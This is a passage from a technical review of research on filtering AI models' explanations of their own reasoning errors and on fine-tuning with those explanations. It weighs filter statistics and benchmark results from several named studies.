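More detailed categories didn't help. With a large set of labels, the analysis often labelled the same error differently across runs, and human experts found that the alternatives were often equally valid. Woodward and colleagues therefore used only four categories: factual, mathematical, logical and executional. The factual category covers both misremembering physics and misreading the question, so it describes the fault without identifying its cause.

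### How much can a filter improve the data?

If about a third of explanations are wrong, researchers need a way to remove them before training on the rest. A filter usually can't test whether an explanation is right, so it tests something related, such as whether the correction leads to the right answer. None of the filters below can check a causal claim, which needs a counterfactual test.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 explanations, of which 700 are right, and a filter passes 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. That leaves 630 right and 150 wrong. The filter reduces the share of wrong explanations from 30% to about 19% (150/780), but it also removes 70 right ones.

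The calculation is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{after} \;=\; \frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{before} \;\times\; \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Here the filter multiplies the odds that an explanation is right by the ratio of the pass rates, 90/50 = 1.8, which raises them from 700/300 to 4.2. A stricter filter improves accuracy only if it raises that ratio. A filter that passed 9% of the right explanations and 5% of the wrong ones would discard 92% of the data, and 81% of the remaining explanations would be right, the same as before.

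The result also depends on how many explanations were right before filtering. If only 30% were, the same filter would raise that to just 44%. A second filter with the same pass rates would raise the original 81% to 88%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. If both filters make mistakes on the same explanations, the second adds little.

### Does the corrected answer match the reference?

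The easiest filter to apply has the model finish its correction and checks the final answer against the reference. This removes corrections that break off, contain a new mistake or reach a different answer. An and colleagues left the reference out of the prompt, so this check was a real test of GPT-4's corrections.

When the reference is in the prompt, the model can copy the right answer. For example, PaLM 2's wrong explanation of the babysitting problem could have ended with the correct $10 and passed.

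More invented numbers show how much this weakens the filter. Start again with 700 right explanations and 300 wrong ones:

| | Right explanations that pass | Wrong explanations that pass | Share right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference not in the prompt | 90% (630) | 20% (60) | 91% |
| Reference in the prompt | 99% (693) | 95% (285) | 71% |

In the second row, nearly all explanations, right or wrong, pass the filter. Passing multiplies the odds that an explanation is right by only 1.04, so a correct final answer is almost no evidence for the explanation.

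The filter can also do harm when the reference is wrong. It would discard an explanation of the meridian answer that pointed out that the Cimarron meridian is also wrong, because that explanation wouldn't match the reference, but it would pass one that invented a fault and accepted the Cimarron meridian.

### Does the text reveal the answer?

Yang and colleagues used a different filter on their replacement steps, discarding any text that contains the final answer. This catches the crudest kind of answer leakage.

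A filter that checks only for the final answer misses explanations that give away the solution without stating that answer. For example, "Halve 48, then add the result to 48" doesn't contain the answer, 72, but leaves only arithmetic to do.

The search also discards good explanations. The model fault description given earlier for the Natalia problem would fail because it ends with "so the total should be 72". If a model's first error is in the last step, any correct replacement for that step contains the answer, so the search skews the data towards early errors. If the answer is "no" or "2", the search will also match many sentences that don't reveal it.

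Filtering out explanations that contain the correct answer does not test whether the remaining ones are right. Right explanations may well be more likely than wrong ones to contain the answer, and if so, the filter slightly lowers the share that are right. It needs to be combined with a test of correctness.

### Can the model succeed from the correction?

A stronger test is to insert the corrected step into the failed attempt, remove everything after it, and have the model continue from there several times. If at least one continuation reaches the right answer, the correction passes. Since the model no longer has the reference, it can copy the answer only if the corrected step reveals it.

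The results from Yang and colleagues in the first section suggest how well this works on hard problems. With 32 continuations each, about 24% of the corrections written with the reference would have passed, but so would about 9% of "corrections" that left the original wrong step in place.

The test also rejects many good corrections, because the model can still fail on difficult steps that come after a correct one. If the model has a 1% chance of finishing correctly from a good correction, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries is 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%, so the filter discards that correction the other 72% of the time. More continuations would save some good corrections, but would also let more bad ones through by luck.

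This filter also favours steps that leak the solution, because a step is easier to continue from when it contains more of the solution. The filter tests only the replacement step, so any written explanation that comes with it could be wrong even if the step is right. Yang and colleagues also tried filtering their corrections before training.

### Does the explanation help the model to answer?

*FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written explanation helped a model correct its answer. The researchers grouped the model's errors by similarity and chose a typical one from each group. A person explained the error in writing, and the researchers gave the model this explanation along with the question and its wrong answer. If the model still answered incorrectly, the person revised the explanation and tried again. After several failures, they moved on to a different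 error.

Only 4–11 explanations per model and dataset were needed. GPT-4o mini condensed them into a short piece of advice, which the model then received before every new question. The researchers compared this with advice made from unchecked explanations by GPT-4o mini, and with advice made from correct solutions alone. The table gives the average change in score across 11 models, compared with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting:

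| Advice made from | CounterBench (what-if questions) | GSM8K | ReasonIF (following instructions while reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked explanations by people | +8.66 | +1.55 | +11.99 |
| Unchecked explanations by GPT-4o mini | −2.49 | −8.31 | −0.50 |
| Correct solutions only | +0.34 | −2.11 | −0.25 |

Avsian and colleagues credit the checking for the difference between the first two rows, but people wrote the checked explanations and a small model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the unchecked ones. To separate the effects, the researchers would need to put the model's explanations through the same check, or use the human ones without it. Still, the unchecked explanations did worse than no advice, which is a good reason not to use a small model's explanations unfiltered.

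An explanation can pass this check without describing the fault correctly. "The answer is 72" would probably pass. A vague suggestion to try again might also pass, since models sometimes succeed on a second attempt. Repeated revision makes it more likely that a bad explanation will pass. If a useless explanation had a 20% chance of passing each time, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of five versions passed.

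Passing the check also shows only that an explanation works on one question. When Avsian and colleagues gave models the checked explanations in full, without condensing them into general advice, scores on GSM8K fell by 5.96 points, even though each explanation had fixed the error it was written for.

Much of the benefit doesn't depend on which model's errors the explanations describe. On CounterBench, advice based on Qwen-7B's own errors raised its score by 8.1 points. Advice based on the larger Qwen-14B's errors raised it by 6.7 points, though advice from one of the Gemma models made no difference. The explanations seem to contain more about how to do the task than about any one model's peculiarities.

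### Scores from a judge model

A judge model is the most flexible automatic filter because it can read the explanation itself. It can reject generic advice, detect when an explanation contradicts the answer it describes, or compare the claimed error with the reference. The strong judges that Chirkova and colleagues tested agreed with a person 85–90% of the time, while an open model with 10.7 billion parameters agreed only 60% of the time.

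A filter would rarely do as well as the strong judges did there, because those judges had a human-written explanation to compare against. Without one, the judge has to work out what went wrong by itself, which is the task GPT-4o got right about two thirds of the time. If the judge is the same model that wrote the explanation, it may also repeat the misunderstanding and approve the bad explanation.

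*SRPO* tests filtering reflections by score. The researchers removed the 8% of reflections that had scored 1 or 2 and trained the model again. Its score on a competition maths test rose from 73.3% to 73.6%, which is well within the noise for a test of 30 problems.

They attribute this to the method, which trains the model towards the predictions it makes when a reflection is in the prompt. A vague reflection hardly changes those predictions, so it hardly affects training. That seems plausible for generic advice, but a specific and confident wrong diagnosis could change the predictions a lot. Such a diagnosis might also score well for helpfulness, and then this filter would not have removed it.

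Three models scored the same reflections, and each pair agreed 92–93% of the time, where agreement meant scores no more than one point apart on a five-point scale. Most scores were at the top of the scale, so the models could reach a high rate even if they disagreed about which reflections were better.

### Human rating

Researchers still measure the other filters against human judgment. An and colleagues had people rate some of GPT-4's corrections, and the *SRPO* researchers had two doctoral students rate 100 reflections. The students rated 68–74% effective, which required a usable diagnosis specific to the problem, 18–22% redundant, and 8–10% harmful. Their agreement was 0.81, whereas Claude and Gemini had scored 0.23 to 0.64 on the same scale for types of failure.

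Unlike a program that compares answers, a person can notice that the reference is wrong or that the explanation is about reasoning the model abandoned. But people need to know the subject, and Woodward and colleagues found that even experts can accept several descriptions of the same error. A fluent explanation may also persuade a rater who doesn't work through the problem.

Time is the main obstacle to rating every explanation by hand. At one minute each, the 558,960 items in the smaller count of CoTErrorSet would take more than 9,000 hours. A faster approach is to rate a random sample and measure what fraction of the right and wrong explanations in it pass an automatic filter. The sample has to be fairly large. If 70 of 100 explanations are right, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 61% to 79%, and the estimate of how often wrong explanations pass the filter is much rougher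 because it is based on only 30.

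## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on error explanations?

Fine-tuning a model on error explanations usually improves it. The cause of the improvement is harder to identify, because the training text normally includes corrected solutions as well, and a much stronger model has often written both the explanations and the solutions. An and colleagues had GPT-4 explain other models' errors. *LEMMA* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Self-Error-Instruct* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o in a similar role.

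In three other studies, the model explains its own errors. *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) applies this to maths and common-sense questions, and *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) to harmful answers. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (October 2026) applies it to agents that search the web, write code and use other software.

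| Study | Who made the error? | Who explained it? | How did the researchers use the reference? | Text trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | GPT-4 and several weaker models | GPT-4 | Only as a filter | Wrong step, explanation and corrected solution |
| Chen and colleagues | Mainly the model being trained | The same model, or GPT-3.5 | Not in the prompt, which warned that the answer might be harmful | Explanation |
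| Zhang and colleagues | The model being trained | The same model | In the prompt, and as a filter | Comment on the first error, and corrected solution |
| Pan and colleagues | The model being trained, and GPT-4o on purpose | GPT-4o | As a filter | A solution that goes wrong, notes the error and recovers |
| Yu and colleagues | The model being trained | GPT-4o | To find the wrong answers | New problems of the types the model got wrong |
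| *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* | The model being trained | The same model | Only to mark the attempt as failed | New examples of the right procedure |

### Explanations written by GPT-4

An and colleagues collected wrong solutions from GPT-4 and five weaker models or model families. GPT-4 then corrected them, with four example corrections in its prompt. After filtering, 12,523 corrections remained for GSM8K and 6,306 for MATH, a set of competition problems.

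Before generating these, they rated 50 corrections of LLaMA-2-70B's errors on GSM8K by hand and judged 35 excellent, 11 good and 4 poor. Excellent and good corrections both had to have the right step and a reasonable explanation, but good ones continued less smoothly from the steps before. This fits with the study by Chirkova and colleagues, in which GPT-4o got 15 of 17 GSM8K explanations right. With only 50 ratings, the true share of poor corrections could easily be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

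The standard for a reasonable explanation was also fairly lenient. In one problem, a man walks three dogs at a time, and the wrong solution divides his 20 working hours a week by 3 to get the number of walks. GPT-4's explanation was that this is "not correct for finding the number of three-dog walks", and that we should count the 30-minute and 60-minute walks instead. The explanation doesn't mention that the solution divided hours by dogs.

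In a training example for the Natalia problem, the input would be the question and the wrong solution, and the output would be the number of the wrong step, an explanation of the error, and the corrected solution from that step on. Fine-tuning makes only the output more likely, so the model doesn't learn to double 48 from the wrong solution. An and colleagues mixed these examples with ordinary worked solutions.

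At test time, the models only answered questions and didn't correct mistakes, so any improvement had to carry over from explaining mistakes to solving problems. LLaMA-2-70B improved from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 25.0% on MATH. Across five models and five tests, all 25 scores rose, by 1.7 points on average.

The researchers saved 20 versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best test score. This inflates all the scores, but probably not the difference between them, since averaging the scores of the best three versions gives the same 2.1-point gain for LLaMA-2-70B on GSM8K.

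The researchers also looked for signs of how the training worked. Models trained on corrections assigned wrong solutions a lower probability, relative to right ones, than models trained on ordinary solutions did. But the solutions tested came from the correction data, which included text the first group had just seen in training, so some of the difference may be memorisation.

### How much of the gain comes from extra text?

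The corrections increased the training data from about 32,000 examples to 45,000, and the extra data might have helped regardless of its content. An and colleagues therefore ran two comparisons with equal numbers of examples. In one, they removed 13,000 ordinary solutions to make room for the corrections. In the other, they extracted the corrected solutions from the corrections and added them to the ordinary data as plain solutions. Training with corrections still did better for four of the five models, all except the smallest, LLaMA-2-7B.

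Corrections are slightly longer than ordinary solutions, so they also compared equal numbers of tokens. These are the GSM8K scores:

| Training data | LLaMA-2-70B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| About 32,000 ordinary solutions | 81.4% | 62.9% |
| Ordinary solutions, 5.8 million tokens | 82.1% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary solutions and corrections, 5.8 million tokens | 83.5% | 65.7% |

By this measure, extra text accounts for a third of the larger model's gain and nearly half of the smaller one's. The corrections account for the remaining 1.4 and 1.5 points. On a test of 1,319 questions, 1.4 points is only about 18 questions, which could be chance if only one model had improved. The similar result for the other model makes chance less likely. Adding another million tokens of ordinary solutions raised LLaMA-2-70B only to 82.2%, so more text of the same kind was no longer helping much. It also did worse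 when the researchers left the explanations out of the corrections.

Pan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with newer models. Their training text is one continuous solution. For the Natalia problem, it might start with 48 × 2 = 96, followed by a reflection that "half as many" requires division, and then 24 and 72. GPT-4o writes the reflection and everything after it, either repairing the wrong step or starting again with a different approach.

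The errors come from two places. The student model, LLaMA3-8B, made some of them itself. GPT-4o wrote others on purpose, choosing types of error that the student tends to make. The results show how much each part contributed:

| Training text for LLaMA3-8B | Examples | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own correct solutions | 86,500 | 67.3% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary solutions by GPT-4o | 88,600 | 72.1% | 31.8% |
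| GPT-4o's corrections of the student's errors | About 89,000 | 74.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o's corrections of the student's errors and of invented ones | 88,900 | 79.2% | 38.3% |

Training on GPT-4o's solutions instead of the student's raised the MATH score by 10.7 points. Having GPT-4o correct the student's real errors added only 0.3 points more. Most of the benefit of training on errors came from having GPT-4o invent the errors as well as correct them, which added another 6.2 points.

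Pan and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the invented errors, since one small model's errors are rather alike. Invented errors may also cover more questions, because GPT-4o can write a wrong solution to a problem that the student always solves. Either way, the result casts some doubt on the idea that a model learns most from its own mistakes. The examples with corrections are longer than ordinary solutions, so the numbers of training tokens weren't equal.

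Pan and colleagues cut each wrong solution off at its first error. When they kept the later wrong steps, the MATH score fell from 38.3% to 22.8%, well below the score from fine-tuning on ordinary GPT-4o solutions.

Yu and colleagues use explanations to choose what the student model practises, but never train it on the explanations themselves. GPT-4o analyses the student's errors and gives each a few key phrases, which the researchers group into types of error. For each type, GPT-4o then writes new training problems based on a few of the student's failures. The student improved on maths tests both similar to and different from its training problems.

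New problems can help more than explanations. An and colleagues had GPT-4 write variations on the questions in their correction data. Adding these raised LLaMA-2-70B from 25.0% to 29.3% on MATH, while adding the original corrections had raised it by only 1.4 points. GPT-4 wrote nearly everything for the new problems, including the references, each of which was the most common of three answers it gave.

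### Explaining its own errors with the answer in view

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether small models could learn to correct themselves without text from a stronger one. They used LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma-7B, and went through these steps separately for each:

1. The model answers each training question several times.
2. The researchers pair its wrong solutions with right ones that it wrote for the same question.
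3. With the right solution in the prompt, the model copies out each step of the wrong one and comments on it. The last comment has to give the right answer.
4. A program discards critiques that skip a step, alter a step or end with the wrong answer.
5. The model revises its wrong solution using the critique. If the revision is still wrong, the researchers discard the critique.
6. They cut each remaining critique down to the comment on the first error. They then fine-tune the model to write this comment and a corrected solution without seeing the right one.

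The reference here is the model's own work, so it is unlikely to leak a method the model could never have found. But questions the model always gets wrong produce no training data, and those are the questions where it most needs help.

On GSM8K, the researchers kept only 25.5% of LLaMA's critiques and 8.8% of Gemma's after filtering. At step 5, 60% of LLaMA's remaining critiques and 73% of Gemma's failed because the model didn't produce a solution with the right answer, even though the critique contained it. More critiques survived on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where the model only has to copy the right option.

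After training, the model revises answers that already exist, so something has to decide which ones need revision. Zhang and colleagues call this the verifier, and the results depend heavily on it:

| Who decides which answers to revise? | LLaMA-2-13B on GSM8K | Gemma-7B on GSM8K | Average change, both models on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (first answers only) | 37.2% | 36.3% | – |
| A verifier trained from the same model | 37.5% | 36.7% | About 0 points |
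| GPT-4 | 41.4% | 42.5% | +6.3 points |
| The answer key | 46.0% | 47.4% | +13.8 points |

The paper's headline gain of 14.6%, obtained with GPT-4 as the verifier, is a relative increase. A rise from 40% to 46%, for example, is a relative increase of 15%. The gain disappears when the small model is its own verifier.

One likely reason is that the training data contain only wrong solutions. The model learns to find an error in every solution, so it may well report a nonexistent one when the answer is right. Revising answers is therefore risky without a good verifier, and the small verifiers were poor. About 63% of LLaMA's first answers on GSM8K were wrong, but its own verifier chose only 19% of them for revision.

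When trained and untrained models both use the answer key to choose what to revise, the difference in their scores shows the effect of training. On GSM8K, training raised LLaMA's score by 6.3 points, from 39.7% to 46.0%, and Gemma's by 9.7 points, from 37.7% to 47.4%. The small models wrote all the training text, so these gains don't come from text written by a stronger model.

However, these gains are in revising answers, and don't show that the models became better at answering in the first place. The main results also don't compare revision with solving the flagged questions again from scratch, which would have fixed some answers too.

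Training LLaMA on the first error alone again worked better than training it to comment on every step, which lowered its score with the answer key from 49.5% to 46.4% in a separate test.

### Explaining errors without seeing the answer

A prompt can also state that a model's answer is bad without including a better one. Chen and colleagues did this with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model with no safety training. They first asked it to answer dangerous questions in a "harmful, unethical and offensive" way. Then they showed it each answer and asked it to explain why the answer might be harmful.

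The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on these explanations together with ordinary good answers. The training prompt asked only for a critique and didn't suggest that anything was harmful. The warning therefore plays the same part as the hidden reference in other methods. GPT-4 judged the results on 1,523 dangerous questions, with people checking its judgments:

| Fine-tuning data for Alpaca | Harmless answers |
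|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| Good answers | 63.0% |
| Good answers, and its own explanations written without the warning | 63.3% |
| Good answers, and its own explanations written with the warning | 72.4% |
| Good answers, and explanations by GPT-3.5 | 74.1% |

Nearly all the benefit depends on the warning. Without it, Alpaca often approved of bad answers. For example, when an answer gave out a film executive's home address, Alpaca's critique was only that the answer was correct. With the warning, Alpaca explained that revealing the address could put him in danger.

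Leaving the warning out of the training prompt also helped. In a version that used harmful answers from an existing dataset, keeping it in lowered the harmless rate from 71.0% to 67.4%.

The warning can also be false. Only about 72% of the answers that Alpaca wrote on request were harmful. If the rest stayed in the data, Alpaca had to explain harm that wasn't there, much as PaLM 2 invented a fault in its true statement about robots.

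Chen and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to argue that learning to judge answers should help a model to write them. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a label *t* (harmful or harmless), they derive

$$P(t \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, t)$$

The left side is, for example, the probability that a given answer is harmless, and training on explanations should improve the model's estimate of it. The right side is the probability that the model writes that answer when asked for a harmless one. The derivation assumes that the label doesn't depend on the question, which is doubtful for dangerous questions. More importantly, a neural network's responses to two different prompts need not obey Bayes' theorem.

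The experiments support the conclusion better than the theorem does. Fine-tuning on error explanations raised Alpaca's accuracy at telling harmful answers from harmless ones from 54.5% to 72.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it only to 54.9%.

This argument also requires that the trained model be asked for a harmless answer at test time. The method does this with a reminder in the prompt to be harmless, ethical and inoffensive. Chen and colleagues don't state whether the models they compared it with received the same reminder. If they didn't, some of the gain from 63.0% to 72.4% could come from the reminder.

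The model trained on explanations written without the warning scored only 63.3%, even though the method was otherwise the same and apparently included the reminder. This suggests that the reminder has little effect. It could still account for much of the gain if training on those explanations harmed the model and the reminder offset that harm. Giving every model the reminder would settle the question.

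*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* gives the model even less information. Its main experiments use Qwen3.6-27B as an agent on tasks with automatic checks. The only reason the model receives for a failure is one of five labels, such as a wrong answer or too many steps. The model then writes up to 24 short training examples.

The researchers train an adapter on these examples. The adapter is a small set of extra weights, at most about 0.02% of the model's size, that they can attach or remove. Writing the examples and training the adapter takes about eight minutes on one graphics processor. The agent tries the task again with the adapter and, if that fails, once more without it.

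The model also writes a rationale for each example, but the researchers don't train on the rationales. In one task, the agent had to list the filling ingredients from a recording of a pie recipe. It wrote "lemon juice" and "vanilla extract", but the correct answer listed freshly squeezed lemon juice and pure vanilla extract.

The resulting examples covered transcribing a recording, picking out the relevant section, removing quantities, sorting the items and checking the format. With the adapter, the agent got the list exactly right. The model's only feedback had been that its answer was wrong, so it had no way to identify the missing words as the problem. Unless the second try succeeded by luck, a lesson can evidently work without correctly describing the error.

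Because the method allows up to three attempts, the fair comparison is with three attempts by the untrained agent:

| Tasks | First attempt | Up to three attempts, no training | Self-directed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 38.8% | 49.7% | 55.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.7% | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| Claw-Eval (office software) | 64.4% | 73.9% | 73.3% |
| MiniWoB++ (web pages, four types of task) | 42% | 55% | 54% |

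The model solved 10 more of the 165 GAIA tasks with training than with repeated attempts. On the other tests, training made little or no difference to the number solved.

The adapters helped more when the agent faced the same tasks again. The researchers retested the agent three times on 185 tasks it had failed, allowing two attempts each time. With adapters, it solved 35 of them in all three rounds, compared with 18 without. Some of the benefit also carried over to new tasks. Adapters trained on easy GAIA tasks raised the number of harder tasks solved from 35 to 44 out of 86, while a second attempt without training raised it only to 37.

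The content of the lesson also mattered. On GAIA, the adapters fixed 21 of 101 failures. When the researchers deliberately used the adapter from the least similar task, fewer than 10% of retries succeeded, which is worse than retrying with no adapter.

### Does a stronger author help?

Only Chen and colleagues directly compare training a model on its own explanations with training it on a stronger model's. On their task, Alpaca got most of the gain from its own explanations, which raised its harmless rate by 9.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by another 1.7 points, a difference of about 26 of the 1,523 questions, which could easily be chance.

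Safety errors may be unusually easy for a model to explain. Alpaca listed ways to insult an imam when asked, then explained quite well why its answer could incite religious hatred. It already had the knowledge needed for that explanation but hadn't used it when answering. But to explain an error in a maths solution without a reference, a model has to solve at least part of the problem it has just failed.

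An appendix by An and colleagues on the choice of corrector shows how hard it is to correct a model's errors. They rated 20 corrections by GPT-3.5 and found nearly half of them poor, so they used GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 reached the right answer for 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's errors on MATH and 26.9% of GPT-3.5's, but only 8.0% of its own (217 of 2,696).

Only about 3% of the MATH corrections were GPT-4 explaining its own errors. Nearly all the text that improved LLaMA-2 came from a stronger model explaining a weaker one's errors. The low share doesn't prove that GPT-4 was unable to recognize its own mistakes, because it tended to fail on harder problems, which are also harder to correct.

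The gains reported by Pan and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues likewise include any benefit from GPT-4o being more capable than their students. When Pan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with an open model with 70 billion parameters, their method still beat the alternatives. They conclude that the gains come from the method and not the teacher. However, this teacher is almost nine times the size of LLaMA3-8B, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the student wrote its own corrections.

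Including the reference in the prompt should reduce the need for a stronger model to write the explanations. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues described in the first section, adding the reference improved a small model's corrections more than switching to a larger model did. Zhang and colleagues show that small models can write useful training text when given the reference, but they didn't train the same models on a stronger model's critiques for comparison.

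The critiques that passed the filters probably also over-represent easy errors, since the model had to write a correct revision for each one.

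## Does the explanation add anything to the wrong and right answers themselves?

To answer this, researchers have to compare two prompts or training sets with the same questions, wrong answers and references, and include the explanations in only one: (*x*, *w*, *r*) against (*x*, *w*, *e*, *r*). If they compare (*x*, *w*, *e*, *r*) with (*x*, *r*) instead, they can't tell whether the explanation or the wrong answer caused any difference.

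Explanations may add little, because a model that explains its own error with the reference in its prompt writes nothing it couldn't work out later from the same texts. For example, anyone who reads the Natalia question and sees 48 × 2 beside 48/2 can tell that the model doubled when it should have halved. The explanation might still help by doing that work in advance, much as writing out intermediate steps helps with a maths problem. An explanation from a stronger model may also contain knowledge that the weaker one lacks.

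### What Tong and colleagues trained on

CoTErrorSet, the collection with PaLM 2's explanations of its own errors, would be well suited to this comparison, but Tong and colleagues used it differently. In a method called mistake tuning, they fine-tuned two versions of Flan-T5, an older Google model, on both correct and incorrect reasoning. Each training text *p* joins a question *Q*, a prefix *S* that labels the reasoning as correct or incorrect, and the reasoning *R*:

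$$p = [Q \oplus S \oplus R], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|p|} \log P(p_t \mid p_{<t})$$

The second formula is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each token of *p* given the tokens before it. The Natalia problem would produce two training texts, one with the solution that ends in 72 and one with the solution that ends in 144, each with its label. Neither text would include PaLM 2's explanation that it mistook multiplication for division.

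| Model | Training text | GSM8K | MathQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large (780 million parameters) | Correct reasoning | 14.28% | 42.79% | 13.10% |
| | Correct and incorrect reasoning | 18.36% | 48.95% | 18.07% |
| Flan-T5-xl (3 billion parameters) | Correct reasoning | 23.81% | 47.24% | 17.81% |
| | Correct and incorrect reasoning | 24.29% | 52.22% | 20.99% |

Some later papers describe this experiment incorrectly. For example, *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) says that the Flan-T5 models improved after fine-tuning on PaLM 2's types of mistakes and reasons for them. The formula shows that the models weren't trained on either, so the gains are evidence about labelled wrong answers, not explanations.

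The gains are uncertain evidence even about wrong answers. On GSM8K, the smaller model got about 54 more questions right, but the larger one got about 6 more, which could easily be chance. The models trained on both kinds of reasoning also had more text to learn from, and equal-size comparisons by An and colleagues suggest that extra text can produce part of such a gain.

Tong and colleagues did use the explanations in a prompting method called self-rethinking. PaLM 2 answers a question, reads some examples of past mistakes, and judges whether it has just made a similar one. If it thinks so, it answers again. This scored 65.1% on GSM8K, compared with 56.3% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. They then varied the information about past mistakes:

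| Information in the prompt | GSM8K | LogiQA (logic questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 50.21% |
| Types of error and reasons for them | 62.70% | 48.57% |
| Types, reasons and correct examples | 65.70% | 51.01% |
| Types, reasons, correct and incorrect examples | 65.13% | 49.21% |

Nearly all the improvement over chain-of-thought prompting remains when the prompt contains nothing about past mistakes, so most of it seems to come from asking the model to check its answer. Adding the types and reasons lowered both scores by 1.6 points. This could also be chance, and Tong and colleagues describe the results as relatively similar. The table has no row with correct and incorrect examples but without explanations, which we would need to tell whether the explanations add anything.

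The printed example of self-rethinking is the Natalia problem. The first past mistake in the prompt is "Misapplication of Algebraic Identities", which has little to do with a problem about selling half as many clips. PaLM 2 still replied that it had made a mistake, and its second answer was 72. A more relevant mistake may have appeared later in the prompt, but the suggestion that something might be wrong could also have been enough on its own.

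### The same prompts with and without explanations

Alazraki and colleagues did make the direct comparison. They gave each model eight examples followed by a new task, with the examples in one of three formats:

- question and right answer
- question, wrong answer and right answer
- question, wrong answer, explanation of the error and right answer

The wrong answers came from older Llama models. GPT-4 wrote the explanations with both the wrong and right answers in its prompt, so no model was explaining its own errors.

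The experiments covered seven models and four maths datasets, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K and ASDiv) to admissions tests (AQuA) and competition problems (PRM800K). On each dataset, the models had to solve new questions, edit wrong answers and label answers as right or wrong. On PRM800K, they also had to label individual steps. This makes 91 combinations of model, dataset and task.

The models scored higher without the explanations in 80 of the 91 combinations, or 88%. They scored higher with them in nine, and two were ties. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

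| Task | Effect of adding wrong answers to the examples | Further effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a new question | +1.6 | −1.9 |
| Editing a wrong answer | +4.4 | −2.2 |
| Labelling an answer | +5.6 | −6.2 |

The explanations cancelled all the benefit of the wrong answers on two of the tasks and half of it on editing, where we might expect explanations to help most.

Mistakes in the explanations probably aren't why they didn't do better. Hand ratings by An and colleagues showed that GPT-4 is good at explaining errors in GSM8K problems, yet the explanations didn't win any of the 21 combinations on GSM8K.

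Length is harder to rule out as the reason the explanations lowered the scores, because eight paragraphs of irrelevant text might have lowered them as much. Alazraki and colleagues did check whether wrong answers help just by making the prompt longer. They extended the first format from eight examples to fourteen, making it about as long as the second, and the second still did better in over 80% of cases. But the format with explanations is even longer, and they don't report a similar check for it.

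The large loss on labelling may have a more specific cause. Models had to write a justification before each label, and all eight explanations in the prompt describe an error, so a model that imitates them will tend to find errors in right answers too. The biggest drop of all was on labelling, where one version of Cohere's Command R model scored 70.4 on ASDiv without explanations and 37.9 with them. This was also worse than the 54.8 it scored after seeing only right answers.

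The 91 results are also less independent than they look. For each dataset, the researchers used the first eight suitable wrong answers, so one unlucky set of examples could have affected the results for all seven models.

Alazraki and colleagues next tested whether models need to see explanations to write good ones. Four annotators used a scale from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) to rate 300 justifications that models had written while labelling GSM8K answers. The annotators didn't know which prompt each justification came from. The average rating was 0.68 after prompts with only right answers, 0.98 after prompts with wrong and right answers, and 1.01 after prompts that also included explanations.

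In one problem, two aquariums hold 4 and 32 snails, and the difference, 28, is twice the total number of fish. The aquariums have equal numbers of fish, so each has 7. The wrong answer calls this number *x* and never solves for it. After seeing only right answers, a model approved of this answer and claimed that it arrives at 14 fish. After either of the other prompts, the model pointed out that the answer never gives a number.

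So the models could infer what an error explanation should contain from pairs of answers alone. An average score of about 1 is only "fair", though, and raters gave both 0 and 2 slightly more often to justifications the models wrote after seeing explanations.

We can't conclude much about training from this. A prompted model can compare the wrong and right answers in its prompt as it works. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights using thousands of examples, and practice at writing explanations could teach it to notice errors in a way that reading eight explanations doesn't. Alazraki and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work.

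### The same corrections as training data

Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, come closest to making the same comparison for training. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They damaged about 39,000 correct proofs in various ways, for instance by replacing a theorem with a similar one that doesn't apply. This gave them 260,000 wrong proofs, each with a reference. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote one to three sentences on why each proof failed and suggested a fix.

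They fine-tuned three models to repair the proofs, once with the explanations and fixes in the training text and once without. The models then had a single attempt at each of 1,835 new wrong proofs:

| Model | Repaired after training without explanations | Repaired after training with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.2% | 27.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 36.7% | 34.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 36.9% | 31.9% |

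The test proofs come from only 200 theorems, so the exact differences are uncertain, but all three models did worse with explanations. When the researchers trained the two larger models on one type of error at a time, explanations didn't help with any type.

The explanations may have added less here than they would for ordinary maths. The input already includes Lean's error message and the line where the proof failed, so the model doesn't have to find the fault. The order of the text could also matter, because the model learned to write the explanation, then the fix, then the proof, and had to do the same at test time. If the explanation was wrong, the repair probably was too.

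An and colleagues got the opposite result. LLaMA-2-70B did worse when they trained it on GPT-4's corrections without the explanations. At test time, their models answered ordinary questions without writing an explanation first. Explanations may therefore help as training text but do harm when the model has to write one before every answer. Wang and colleagues could test this by putting the explanation after the repaired proof.

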